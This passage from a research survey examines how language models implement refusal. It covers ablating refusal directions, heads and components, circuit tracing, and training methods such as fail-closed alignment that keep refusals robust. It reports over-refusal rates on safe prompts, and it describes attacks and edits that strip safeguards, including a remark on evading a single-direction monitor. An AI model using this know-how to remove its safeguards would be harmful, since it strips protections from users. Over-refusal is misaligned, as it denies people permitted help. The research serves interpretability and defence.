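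The steady rise as more directions were ablated could mean that different prompts depend on different directions, or that the model adds up several contributions and refuses when their total is high enough. The toy model helps rule out two other explanations. If every direction were a complete alternative route to refusal on every prompt, ablating just one would change nothing, but each direction had some effect alone. If refusal needed all of them on every prompt, ablating one would end refusal and ablating more would make no difference, which does not fit the steady rise.

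Directions can be representationally independent and still add up in their effect on refusal. In the x + y model, removing x leaves the reading of y at 3, so neither reading affects the other, but both contribute to the same decision. The standard for representational independence compares the directions with each other and does not test whether later components combine them. The results are therefore better evidence for several separate contributions to refusal than for several complete mechanisms.

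The comparison with difference-in-means directions is also limited because directions from neighbouring layers may largely overlap. If they do, ablating several removes little more than ablating one. Ablating equally large groups of random perpendicular directions would help show how much of the rise comes from removing more of the residual stream.

The search also used the same target replies for every direction, a limitation that Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge. It may have missed some mechanisms, so there could be more directions than it found. But the shared targets could also favour directions that all influence one late step, such as the choice of opening words, which weakens the case that the directions found are separate.

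### What a successful test leaves open

If ablating one component ends most refusals, that rules out a complete backup only on the prompts where the ablation worked. Another route could still cause refusals on other prompts, and the prompts where the ablation fails are a good place to look for one. In Prakash and colleagues' experiments, the selected ablations produced no harmful answer on about 30% of prompts in Llama and 67% in Gemma. Some of those replies may have been deflections or nonsense rather than refusals, and the search may have missed a set that would have worked. Prakash and colleagues propose studying the prompts that consistently resist these edits.

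If a developer weakens one component to reduce over-refusal, components they haven't identified may still cause it. A monitor that tracks only the difference-in-means direction could miss an edit to a representationally independent direction, because the search for such directions limits changes in the monitored one. Training a model to withstand the loss of one direction may also leave it vulnerable to the loss of another, so some training methods use several.

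Tests limited to one kind of request can also miss refusals that depend on something other than the removed components. For example, when Khindkar and Povarova ablated harm features in Gemma 2 9B, the model still refused to disclose instructions.

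## Circuit tracing

Steering and ablation show what happens when a researcher changes a direction, but the model may not use that direction when it normally refuses. Suppose a model refuses whenever a reading u exceeds 2, and one layer computes u as the sum of two earlier readings, x and v. Harmful requests raise x, while v stays at zero on every ordinary prompt. Adding 3 along v makes the model refuse, even though v plays no part in its usual refusals. Ablating v would reveal this, because the model would still refuse harmful requests. But ablation can also push activations to values that rarely occur, so the model may refuse less because the edit disrupted it, even if it doesn't normally use the ablated direction to refuse. Circuit tracing follows the connections from the input to the direction and from the direction to the reply, to check whether an edit and an ordinary refusal use the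 same components.

### Circuits, faithfulness and restoration

Circuit tracing treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention modules (or single heads) and MLPs, and an edge is the part of a later component's input that comes from one earlier component. A researcher can change a single edge by giving the later component the earlier one's output from a different run, while the rest of the model receives the usual output. A circuit is the set of edges behind a behaviour.

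Each test compares two runs. The behaviour is present in the clean run, and the researcher has removed it in the corrupted run, for example by ablating the refusal direction. If m measures the behaviour, a circuit gets two scores:

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

necessity = [m(clean) − m(circuit ablated)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

In the "circuit only" run, the chosen edges carry clean values and all other edges carry corrupted ones. The "circuit ablated" run is the reverse. Suppose the refusal log-odds are 5 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted one. If the "circuit only" run gives 4, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9, and if the "circuit ablated" run gives −3, its necessity is 0.8. Researchers often call a circuit faithful if its faithfulness score is at least 0.85.

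A score far above 1 is also a warning, because it means the circuit exaggerates the model's behaviour. *SafeEvo* (2026) extracted circuits with under 1% of the parameters from models that had only been pretrained. Each circuit on its own refused every harmful request in a new test set, although the full models refused only 15–48%. A circuit that refused all requests, including harmless ones, would do equally well on this test.

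Large models have hundreds of thousands of edges, so researchers rank them by attribution, using the difference in each edge's value between the clean and corrupted runs. An edge with the same value in both runs scores zero, so the choice of corrupted run limits which edges tracing can find.

The restoration test checks whether a circuit affects behaviour through one particular direction r. The researcher ablates the circuit, then returns only the reading along r to its clean value:

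h' = h_a + (h_c·r − h_a·r)r

Here h_a is the activation after ablation and h_c is the clean activation. If refusal returns, the circuit acted mainly through that reading; otherwise, other parts of the activation mattered.

### Refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

The strongest evidence for the single-direction view comes from a restoration test in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (September 2026). Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied a harmful-minus-harmless direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first looked for the earlier edges that produce the reading along this direction, using a corrupted run with the direction ablated at every layer. A graph of 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges rebuilt the reading with 98.8% faithfulness and 93.9% necessity on 64 held-out prompts. Every edge in the graph lies on a complete path from the input to the reading.

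The restoration test used a larger set, the 3,000 highest-ranked edges, whether or not they formed complete paths. The table gives the average refusal log-odds at the end of the prompt.

| Condition | Refusal log-odds |
|---|---|
| No edit | 4.943 |
| Random sets of edges ablated | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Selected edges ablated | −9.734 |
| Selected edges ablated, reading along the direction restored | 4.099 |
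| Selected edges ablated, whole activation restored | 4.943 |

Restoring the single reading recovered (4.099 + 9.734)/(4.943 + 9.734), or 94.2%, of the lost signal (95% confidence interval 90.7–97.6%). Restoring the whole activation necessarily recovered all of it, because later layers then received the same input as in the clean run. The direction therefore leaves about 6% of the loss unexplained, which is the difference between the last two rows.

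Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu limit their claim to this circuit and this measure, and do not conclude that all natural refusal is one-dimensional. They also note that the 699-edge graph shows how the model rebuilds the reading after a particular ablation, which may differ from how a harmful request first produces it.

The design also favours a high recovery. The ablated edges carried values from a run in which the direction had been removed, so most of the damage probably involved that direction. The test shows that this circuit works through the direction, but it could not have found a route to refusal that never used it, because that route would have the same values in both runs and tracing would score its edges zero.

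The model still refused some requests after the researchers ablated the direction, but the number varied between two tests of 64 prompts each. In the test with the 3,000 edges, refusals fell from 60 (93.8%) to 4 (6.3%). In a later test, they fell from 63 (98.44%) to 20 (31.25%), so nearly a third of the original refusals did not depend on the direction. The paper gives no reason for the gap between the results, which is too large to be likely by chance. The tests were separate runs with different baselines, and the prompts, the length of the replies or the way the model sampled its words may also have differed.

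That second test compared two ways of finding a circuit. One traced edges before and after the layer with the refusal direction, then joined the two graphs. The other traced edges directly from input to output. With 10,699 edges each, the joined circuit on its own refused 90.6% of requests and the direct one 51.6%. A direct circuit made only of complete paths needed about twice as many edges to match the joined circuit's faithfulness. This supports splitting the model at that layer. However, the joined circuit passed on the whole activation there, so the result does not show that the single reading was enough.

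### The contrast with sycophancy

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran similar experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to please users with excessive agreement and praise. For both behaviors, they found a small circuit that carried the effect of steering to the output. The refusal circuit had 8,000 of the 194,117 later edges. Steering against refusal lowered the refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%, or to 9.4% when it could act only through this circuit. The sycophancy circuit had 2,998 edges. Steering lowered a sycophancy score, measured out of 100, from 80.2 to 38.7, or to 39.4 through the circuit alone.

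The circuits leading to each direction were much less alike. It took 16,451 connected edges to rebuild a sycophancy direction computed from prompts to the 85% standard, but only 699 to rebuild the refusal direction to nearly 99%. None of the connected graphs reached the standard for a second sycophancy direction, computed from replies, and the largest of them had 14,656 edges.

They then tested how much of ordinary sycophancy the second direction explains. The model answered each question once under an instruction to be sycophantic and once under the opposite instruction, and the researchers swapped activations between the two runs. Swapping only the component along the direction removed 29.7% of the difference in the model's preference for sycophantic answers. Swapping everything except that component removed 48.5%, and swapping the whole activation removed 80.8%. The direction therefore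 accounted for less than a third of the difference, even though it could steer the model strongly.

This 29.7% is not directly comparable with the 94.2% for refusal because the tests differ. The sycophancy test used two natural instructions, while the refusal test used a run with the direction removed. A fairer comparison would swap the reading between a harmful request and a matched harmless one. The difference in circuit size is better evidence that refusal is simpler, though it comes from one model and the two corrupted runs were not identical.

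### Different vectors, shared components

A compact steering circuit could still be specific to the vector a researcher chose. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha tested this in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (April 2026), using Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They treated the steered model as the clean run and the unsteered model as the corrupted one, and scored edges across whole replies instead of a single token. Between 8% and 11% of the edges from the steering layer onwards reproduced 85% of the steering effect, while the remaining edges reproduced almost none of it.

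In Gemma and Llama, a difference-in-means vector and two learned vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. One learned vector was trained to make the desired replies more likely, and the other to favour those replies over contrasting ones. Despite their different directions, the vectors had circuits that overlapped heavily, sharing about 90% of the smaller circuit's edges. A circuit found with one vector also carried the effect of the others, while random circuits twice the size had a faithfulness below 10%.

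This overlap helps explain why so many directions can turn refusal on, since vectors that differ at the steering layer can act through the same later components. But it provides little evidence about ordinary refusals, because the circuits begin where the researchers added the vector. They also added all the vectors at the same layer, and steering at another layer might use other components.

The study also tested two parts of attention separately. A head's attention scores determine which earlier tokens it reads from, and its values determine what it copies from them. Holding the scores at their unsteered levels reduced the steering effect by an average of 8.8%, while holding the values reduced it by 64%. Steering towards or away from refusal therefore works mostly by changing what heads copy.

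The signal within a vector was partly redundant. Cheng and colleagues could set about 40% of a vector's entries to zero at random and keep most of its effect. They could remove 85–96% when they chose the entries by their estimated influence. This suggests that a few entries were especially useful, but no single entry seems to have been essential.

### Components that write the direction

A researcher can remove the refusal direction from the output of each component that writes to the residual stream, instead of editing the stream itself at one point. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (October 2026) did this in four models in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. They began with all the attention modules and MLPs before a chosen layer, then dropped them from the edit one at a time as long as it kept nearly all its effect on refusal. They tested the final selection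 on 512 new requests.

| Model | Components selected (% of upstream) | Effect reproduced (% of full edit) | Success rate when editing only the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.1 | 88.3 | 1.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 37.9 | 96.5 | 3.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 28.6 | 100.5 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2 | 90.9 | 34.6 |

In Gemma and Phi, editing the remaining components had almost no effect. In Mistral Small and Qwen3-4B, it still stopped some refusals, but the effect was smaller even though more than twice as many components were edited. Siu and colleagues suggest that these two models encode refusal more redundantly.

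Another explanation fits at least as well: the selected and remaining components add to one signal, which must be strong enough to produce a refusal. The remaining components cannot be a complete alternative route, because editing only the selected ones had nearly the same effect as the full edit. In Mistral Small especially, some refusals must have stopped when either group was edited alone, as this explanation predicts. Also consistent with it, the selected components supplied only 50–63% of the refusal direction, but the rest was rarely enough to sustain a refusal.

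All these edits target one direction, so they cannot reveal routes that avoid it. Repeating the search with ties broken differently kept a core of 8 to 12 components but changed some of the others, so the selection is not unique either.

Choosing which components to edit also reduced side effects in one model, Phi-4-mini. Removing the direction from every upstream component lowered its MMLU score by 22.4 points and its GSM8K score by 28.1. Editing only the selected components, and only about half of the direction's entries, lowered the scores by 2.0 and 1.4. The other three models lost at most 3 points under either edit, so most of the benefit was in Phi-4-mini.

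Several attention modules wrote along the refusal direction on harmful requests, but on harmless ones they wrote nothing along it or wrote in the opposite direction. MLPs tended to write a similar amount along it on both, so most of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests came from the attention modules.

### What feeds the refusal direction

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for early SAE features that raise the reading along the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B. They calculated how sensitive the later reading was to activations in an early layer, then picked the features whose directions best matched that sensitivity. They used three harmless requests written to be close to the border of refusal: a strategy for hugging someone, a laboratory test of a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to pay.

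The features they found suited each request. They included sexual content and domination for the hugging request, infectious disease for the laboratory request, and scams for the payment request. When the researchers strengthened one of these features on the prompt tokens, Gemma usually refused and gave a related reason. With the scam feature, for example, it declined to help defraud anyone. Features with the opposite influence on the hugging request concerned greetings, farewells and social gestures. Random features had smaller effects on the reading.

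This shows that topic features can contribute to the refusal direction, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do. Gemma had answered all three requests, so the method found features that would cause a refusal if they were stronger. A reader of the post objected that the refusal may be determined before the model writes a justification, in which case the stated reasons would be poor evidence about the cause. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the prompts by hand and the early layer arbitrarily.

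Anthropic found a similar pattern in a larger model, for a request that the model did refuse. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLPs with a more interpretable module that imitates them, then traced which features activate which others on a given prompt to produce an attribution graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, including on a prompt where the user spelled out the name of a weapon letter by letter. Features for the weapon activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which then raised the probability of "I", the first word of the refusal. An attribution graph describes only one prompt, and its accuracy depends on how well the replacement module imitates the original MLPs.

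The strength of the refusal signal also varies along the prompt. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) swapped activations between the harmful and harmless prompts in 40 pairs. The effect on refusal began at the harmful word, peaked at the tokens just after it and was weaker at the end of the prompt. Directions computed only at the final tokens could therefore miss the position where an edit has the most effect.

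### Harmfulness without refusal

If harm features feed a separate refusal signal, removing that signal should leave them in place. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The harmfulness direction also varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. When they removed the chat format's closing markers, where they had found the refusal signal, models refused far fewer harmful requests.

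*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in a multilingual model. At every layer, the model's harm direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the change that accompanied refusal. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was clearest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing towards the output.

Zhao and colleagues separated the harmfulness and refusal directions by asking models whether a request could cause harm. In a reversed version of the test, the correct answer for a harmful request was "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", as expected if the model now treated the request as harmless. Adding the refusal direction also changed it to "No", although a push towards refusal should not make a harmful request seem safe. The refusal direction seems to promote refusal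 words even when they are the wrong answer.

Models still represented requests as harmful in several cases where they no longer refused them. Zhao and colleagues found that prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards generally produced a weak refusal signal, but on some of them the model's activations still grouped with those for harmful requests. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. Both results fit the earlier finding that Llama 3 8B could still pick out unacceptable requests after Arditi and colleagues ablated its refusal direction.

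Zhao and colleagues used the remaining signal to build a detector, Latent Guard. It correctly identified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. An edit that removes refusal may therefore leave developers a usable warning signal.

The harmfulness and refusal signals can also appear at different times in models that reason before they answer. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) could detect harmfulness from the activations throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs pushed the activations strongly towards refusal only at the start of the answer.

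### From single attention heads to groups

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) made an early claim that was more specific than any of these. It reported that altering a single attention head raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 64% in Llama 2 7B and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna 7B. The researchers chose the head separately for each request, picking the one whose alteration most changed the model's output probabilities. Choosing a head for each request cannot explain the whole effect, because altering one head chosen for a whole set of requests still gave a rate of 72%.

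The kind of edit matters more. Zhou and colleagues made the head read equally from all earlier tokens, so it still wrote to the residual stream but no longer picked out the relevant tokens. Shrinking the head's output, which is closer to removing the head, consistently had less effect. Some of the harmful answers may therefore have come from what the altered head wrote rather than from the loss of its normal contribution.

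Later studies treat heads as parts of a chain. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, identified heads that attend to a harmful word, MLP neurons that write along a refusal direction, and later heads that also write along that direction during the reply. Ablating the detection heads weakened the later heads' contribution to refusal, and ablating the neurons weakened it further. Strengthening all three groups in six models raised the share of safe replies under one attack from 43.2% to 69.7% but lowered accuracy on four benchmarks by an average of 1.7%.

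Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, found that an important attention head can be hard to spot from its direct effect on the output. When he tested Qwen3-8B on politically sensitive requests, one middle-layer head ranked only 292nd of 1,152 by this measure. Yet removing it weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads he examined. He calls it a gate because it helps start a signal that later heads amplify.

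Frank then tested whether removing such heads changes what a model writes. For each condition, people labelled 33 Phi-4-mini replies to safety prompts without knowing which edit had produced each one.

| Heads ablated | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate head | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across layers | 8 of 33 |
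| 26 heads across layers | 14 of 33 |

The sample is too small to rule out that removing the gate alone lowers refusal by up to 15 percentage points. But refusal clearly persisted without the gate, and dropped sharply only when Frank ablated heads in several layers together. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the gate weakened two of the three later heads he tested, but even the corresponding edit to several layers left 29 refusals out of 30, by an automated count.

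## Training experiments

Ablating one direction stops most refusals in many models, but editing a finished model does not show why its refusals depend so heavily on one direction. Researchers study this by changing how a model is trained to refuse and then examining how it represents refusal internally. They can also use this approach to test whether training can create additional mechanisms for refusal.

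### Refusal before safety training

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) found that models can refuse harmful requests before fine-tuning, whereas Arditi and colleagues had assumed that they learn to refuse only during it. Three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's refusal direction also controlled refusal in the base model. Adding it caused refusals, and ablating it almost eliminated them. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism already present in both base models. The high readings that Arditi and colleagues found on harmful requests in base models may therefore reflect refusal as well as harmfulness.

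LLaMA 1 7B gave a different result. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, often by claiming it was unable to help, and ablating its refusal direction did not stop these refusals. Ablating the same direction in the chat version did not stop refusals either, although ablating the chat version's own direction did.

Some of these early refusals may come from chatbot text in the pretraining data. LLaMA 1's pretraining data predates ChatGPT's release, so the model cannot have learned from ChatGPT's replies. Readers of the post pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen2's data, and possibly Qwen 1.5's, included instructions with answers. Pythia 12B, whose training data is public, refused 13% of harmful requests in a check reported in the same discussion.

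OLMo-2 1B, a small model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, learned to refuse mostly after pretraining. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that the base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts. After supervised fine-tuning on example replies, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and its refusal direction already resembled the final one. Ablating the refusal direction removed fewer refusals at this stage than after the later stages, which used preferences and rewards. The stages also differed in their data and length, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

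Pretraining can also leave differences that appear only later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that had seen different data at the end of pretraining. The six versions refused at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, then diverged when given the same preference training.

### Repetitive refusal openings

Labunets's study, published in August 2026, proposes that refusal is concentrated partly because refusals tend to begin with the same words. When a model learns to produce the first token of a refusal, the training loss pushes its final activation in this direction:

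push = w_r − w̄

Here w_r is the vector the model uses to score the refusal's first token, and w̄ is the average of all tokens' scoring vectors, weighted by each token's current probability. The push is the negative gradient. If every refusal begins with "I", w_r is the same for every example, so the pushes will be similar unless the model's predictions differ greatly between prompts.

Labunets measures how concentrated a set of vectors is by its stable rank. The vectors form the rows of a matrix, whose singular values s₁, s₂ and so on measure how much the rows extend along successive perpendicular directions, from the largest to the smallest:

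stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁²

Singular values of (3, 1, 1) give 11/9, or about 1.22, because one direction dominates. Singular values of (2, 2, 2) give 12/4, or 3, because the vectors spread equally over three directions.

Suppose the scoring vectors for "I" and "Sorry" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and w̄ is (0.2, 0.2). Two refusals that begin with "I" both push the activation along (0.8, −0.2), so their stable rank is 1. If one begins with "Sorry" instead, it pushes the activation along (−0.2, 0.8), the singular values become 1 and 0.6, and the stable rank rises to 1.36.

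For the first tokens without the model's scoring vectors, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals begin with the same token, 2 if half begin with the most common one, and 16 if refusals are split equally among sixteen first tokens.

To check whether such pushes could have produced OLMo's refusal direction, Labunets took one small training step on the first token of each reply and measured how the activations moved. Refusals moved them towards the refusal direction. Two controls, random English words and replies written after ablation, moved them the other way. The movements caused by refusals had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, close to those of the differences between harmful requests and the harmless average. However, in the middle layer where ablation worked well, the main axis of movement had an average cosine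 similarity of only 0.56 with the refusal direction.

Labunets then varied the openings of refusals, in one test by keeping the model fixed and changing only the set of harmful prompts, so that the refusals began in 1 to 16 different ways. Sets with more varied openings had higher stable ranks, and ablating one direction caused fewer harmful answers for these sets. But the sets contained different prompts, which could also explain the result.

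A fine-tuning experiment avoided this problem. Labunets trained OLMo to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and compared the models when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More openings again gave a higher stable rank and a smaller fall in refusal after ablation. The largest fall at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. With 40 questions, this difference is seven refusals, which could plausibly be due to chance. The effect of ablation also shrank as training continued with the same openings, so the variety of openings cannot be the only influence.

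The study covers one small model family, English prompts and synthetic refusals of chemistry questions. The derivation considers only the first token and supervised fine-tuning, whereas most chat models also go through preference training. A high stable rank doesn't show that a model has several routes to refusal, because one mechanism that adds up several readings could also produce it. Ablating several directions together might still end refusal. Labunets tested only single directions and considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

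### Training under ablation of one direction

A more direct approach is to remove the refusal direction during training and reward the model for refusing anyway. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first found that prompts that got around a model's safeguards lowered the reading along the refusal direction. When they restored the reading to the level usual for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working.

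The researchers therefore fine-tuned three models on harmful requests, ablating the refusal direction on some of those requests and recomputing it every few steps because training changes the activations. The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers when they ablated a refusal direction after training. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), one of the comparison methods, changes the input token vectors to make a harmful answer as likely as possible and trains the model to refuse anyway.

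| Model | No extra training | Ordinary refusal training | CAT | Training under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 36.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 64.4 | 18.8 |

Side effects were small. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from 65.9 to 65.2, and the share of XSTest's safe prompts it answered rose from 97.2% to 97.6%. For Mistral 7B, that share fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, the same as after ordinary refusal training. The method needed about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per update, compared with 11 of each for CAT.

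Some attacks still succeeded, often by getting Llama 3 8B to answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that their direction, computed from standard English instructions, did not cover these cases.

A later method, DeepRefusal, ablates one direction at random layers and tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that recomputing the direction during training caused instability, so DeepRefusal computes it once beforehand. Both methods train the model to refuse with only one direction ablated at a time, so it can still depend on an earlier direction that is no longer being ablated.

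### Fail-Closed Alignment

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, address this by ablating every direction found so far. The name, introduced in February 2026, comes from engineering, where a fail-closed system denies access when part of it breaks. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Find a refusal direction in the current model, using the gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues.
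2. Add it to the directions from earlier rounds.
3. Remove all of these directions from the activations on harmful requests, at every layer and token.
4. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway. On harmless requests, leave the activations alone and train the model to keep its original replies.

The removal step is:

h' = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are an orthonormal basis, meaning perpendicular directions of length 1, for the span of all the directions found so far. If the original directions overlap, removing them one after another can bring back a component along a direction already removed. For example, suppose h = (5, 0, 2) and the directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Removing the first gives (3.2, −2.4, 2), and then removing the second gives (0, −2.4, 2), which has a component of −1.92 along the first. The two directions together span the first two coordinates, so removing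 both at once gives (0, 0, 2), which has no component along either.

Coalson and Hong trained five models with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters for ten rounds, then kept the checkpoint of each model that gave the fewest harmful answers on separate prompts. They compared their method with CAT, DeepRefusal, augmented refusal training and latent adversarial training (LAT). Augmented refusal training teaches a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. LAT resembles CAT but alters activations inside the network. They left out Yu and colleagues' method because they could not reliably reproduce its results.

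The table shows their results averaged over the five models, or four for ablation. All figures are percentages except the last two columns. "Attacked" is the rate of harmful answers to six kinds of prompt designed to get around safeguards, and "ablated" is the rate after ablating a newly computed refusal direction. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, and "passes" counts forward and backward passes per update.

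| Training | Attacked | Ablated | XSTest safe refused | Alpaca refused | Benchmark accuracy | MT-Bench | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 75.4 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 63.4 | 6.6 | – |
| Augmented refusal | 11.1 | 12.1 | 41.2 | 3.2 | 55.4 | 4.9 | 1 + 1 |
| CAT | 4.5 | 5.4 | 53.6 | 5.3 | 62.7 | 5.6 | 11 + 11 |
| LAT | 2.1 | 22.4 | 38.8 | 6.0 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 11 + 11 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 11.8 | 40.4 | 5.8 | 62.8 | 5.8 | 1 + 1 |
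| Fail-closed | 1.6 | 2.5 | 20.4 | 2.5 | 62.9 | 6.3 | 2 + 2 |

Fail-closed training did best on every measure except compute, although its small lead over LAT under attack could be due to chance. The number of passes understates its compute relative to DeepRefusal, because fail-closed training repeats its updates over ten rounds. Coalson and Hong found that six or seven rounds gave most of the benefit.

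The comparison of over-refusal is less reliable. Fail-closed training included 200 XSTest prompts, and the test used 50 others from the same set. The other methods followed their developers' own recipes, which may not have included such prompts. Llama 3 8B trained with CAT refused 82% of XSTest's safe prompts in this study but only 3.4% in the study by Yu and colleagues, who had added XSTest examples to their training data. Much of the gap between methods could therefore come from differences in training data.

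A single measure of how concentrated refusal is evidently does not predict how well a model withstands ablation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that LAT made refusal more concentrated in Llama 2 7B, with one direction accounting for over 54% of the variation in harmful-minus-harmless differences. Yet when Coalson and Hong ablated the difference-in-means direction in a LAT-trained Llama 2 7B, the rate of harmful answers reached only 7%, compared with 66.5% without LAT. In Llama 3 8B, the rate after LAT was 51.5%.

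Fail-closed models also had weak points. Gemma 2 9B still gave harmful answers to 21.5% of requests under an attack that reverses the order of the words. In another test, the researchers wrote the first few words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. Training reduced harmful answers in this test from 49.6% to 21.7% on average, but Llama 3 8B still gave them 83.5–87.5% of the time, even though it was the most robust of the five models under the six main attacks. Its routes to refusal may all act mainly at the start of a reply.

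### Whether the new routes are independent

Coalson and Hong describe the directions as causally independent. Their best evidence is that ablating all ten together in Llama 3 8B raised harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. They also trained a version that ablated only the newest direction in each round. Ablating all of that version's directions together raised harmful answers to 97%.

The fail-closed model can refuse with all ten directions ablated, but this doesn't mean that it has ten routes to refusal. The final round of training rewards refusal under this same ablation, and whatever produces refusal there lies outside the ten directions. A new gradient search on the trained Llama 3 8B found a single direction whose ablation led to harmful answers on 17% of requests, compared with 93% before training. Refusal of that 17% still depended on one direction.

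The ten directions also differ greatly in their effects. Each was added alone while Llama 3 8B responded to harmless requests. Three directions lowered the share of requests it answered to below 10%, and two more lowered it to below 80%. The other five had weaker effects. Directions from the last five rounds were almost inactive on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may build nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions cannot find.

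The method requires very little independence between directions. It accepts a new direction if the part outside the span of the earlier ones is longer than 0.00001, which is true of almost any direction, and the directions need not be at right angles. Coalson and Hong did not test the directions for representational independence, the stricter standard of Wollschläger and colleagues. The joint ablation shows that the model still refuses after the directions are removed together, but it does not show whether the directions affect one another in an ordinary run.

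The attacks suggest that the directions have something in common. Coalson and Hong emphasise that no attack suppressed all the directions completely, but the attacks they describe in detail weakened all of the first five to some degree. One reduced their activity by 10–15%. Two others reduced the activity of the first two by 53–58% and of the next three by 25–45%. The directions would weaken together in this way if they were separate routes to refusal that all depended on the same earlier judgement of harm.

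A shared judgement would limit what more routes can achieve. Let s be the chance that the model fails to recognise a harmful request, and q the chance that any one route fails when the model does recognise it. If the routes otherwise fail independently, the chance that all n of them fail is:

failure rate = s + (1 − s)qⁿ

With s = 0.05 and q = 0.1, the failure rate is 14.5% with one route, 5.1% with three and 5.0% with ten. Beyond three routes, nearly all failures come from the shared judgement.

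Removing refusal directions during training does little to make the model develop a second way of judging harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 were almost at right angles, so every new route to refusal could still use most of the same harm signal after the refusal directions were ablated. The remaining failures are consistent with this explanation, since some successful attacks placed a request in a fictional setting and the fail-closed model did not recognise the harm.

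Attacks in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded at most 4% of the time on any fail-closed model. For the comparison methods, the highest success rates ranged from 17.5% to 31.5%. Coalson and Hong suggest that training may have widened the range of content the model treats as harmful. Weakening the harmfulness direction in a fail-closed model, without changing the refusal directions, would directly test whether the routes to refusal depend on the same judgement of harm.

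### Correcting a model with several routes

Extra routes to refusal can also add mistaken refusals, and can make both mistaken and warranted refusals harder to remove by editing. If any one of three routes is enough to trigger refusal, and each independently does so for 2% of harmless requests, the model refuses 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, of those requests. Removing one route lowers the rate only to 4.0%. If all three routes make the same mistakes, for example by reacting to violent words, removing one does not change the rate.

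This matters for edits that reduce over-refusal, such as Wang and colleagues' ablation, which worked by removing one vector. In a fail-closed model, the same mistaken refusal might have several causes, and a developer would have to find each one. After Coalson and Hong's training, disabling enough safety-related neurons to end most refusals also reduced the models' general accuracy much more than it had before. This helps protect the safeguards from removal, but a developer trying to adjust them by disabling neurons would face the same loss of accuracy.

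Llama 2 7B shows why a developer should correct over-refusal before making refusal redundant. Before this training, it refused 28% of XSTest's safe prompts, far more than the other four models. Training it to keep its original replies would have reinforced those mistakes, so Coalson and Hong used Llama 3 8B's answers to such prompts, but the over-refusal rate still rose to 54%.

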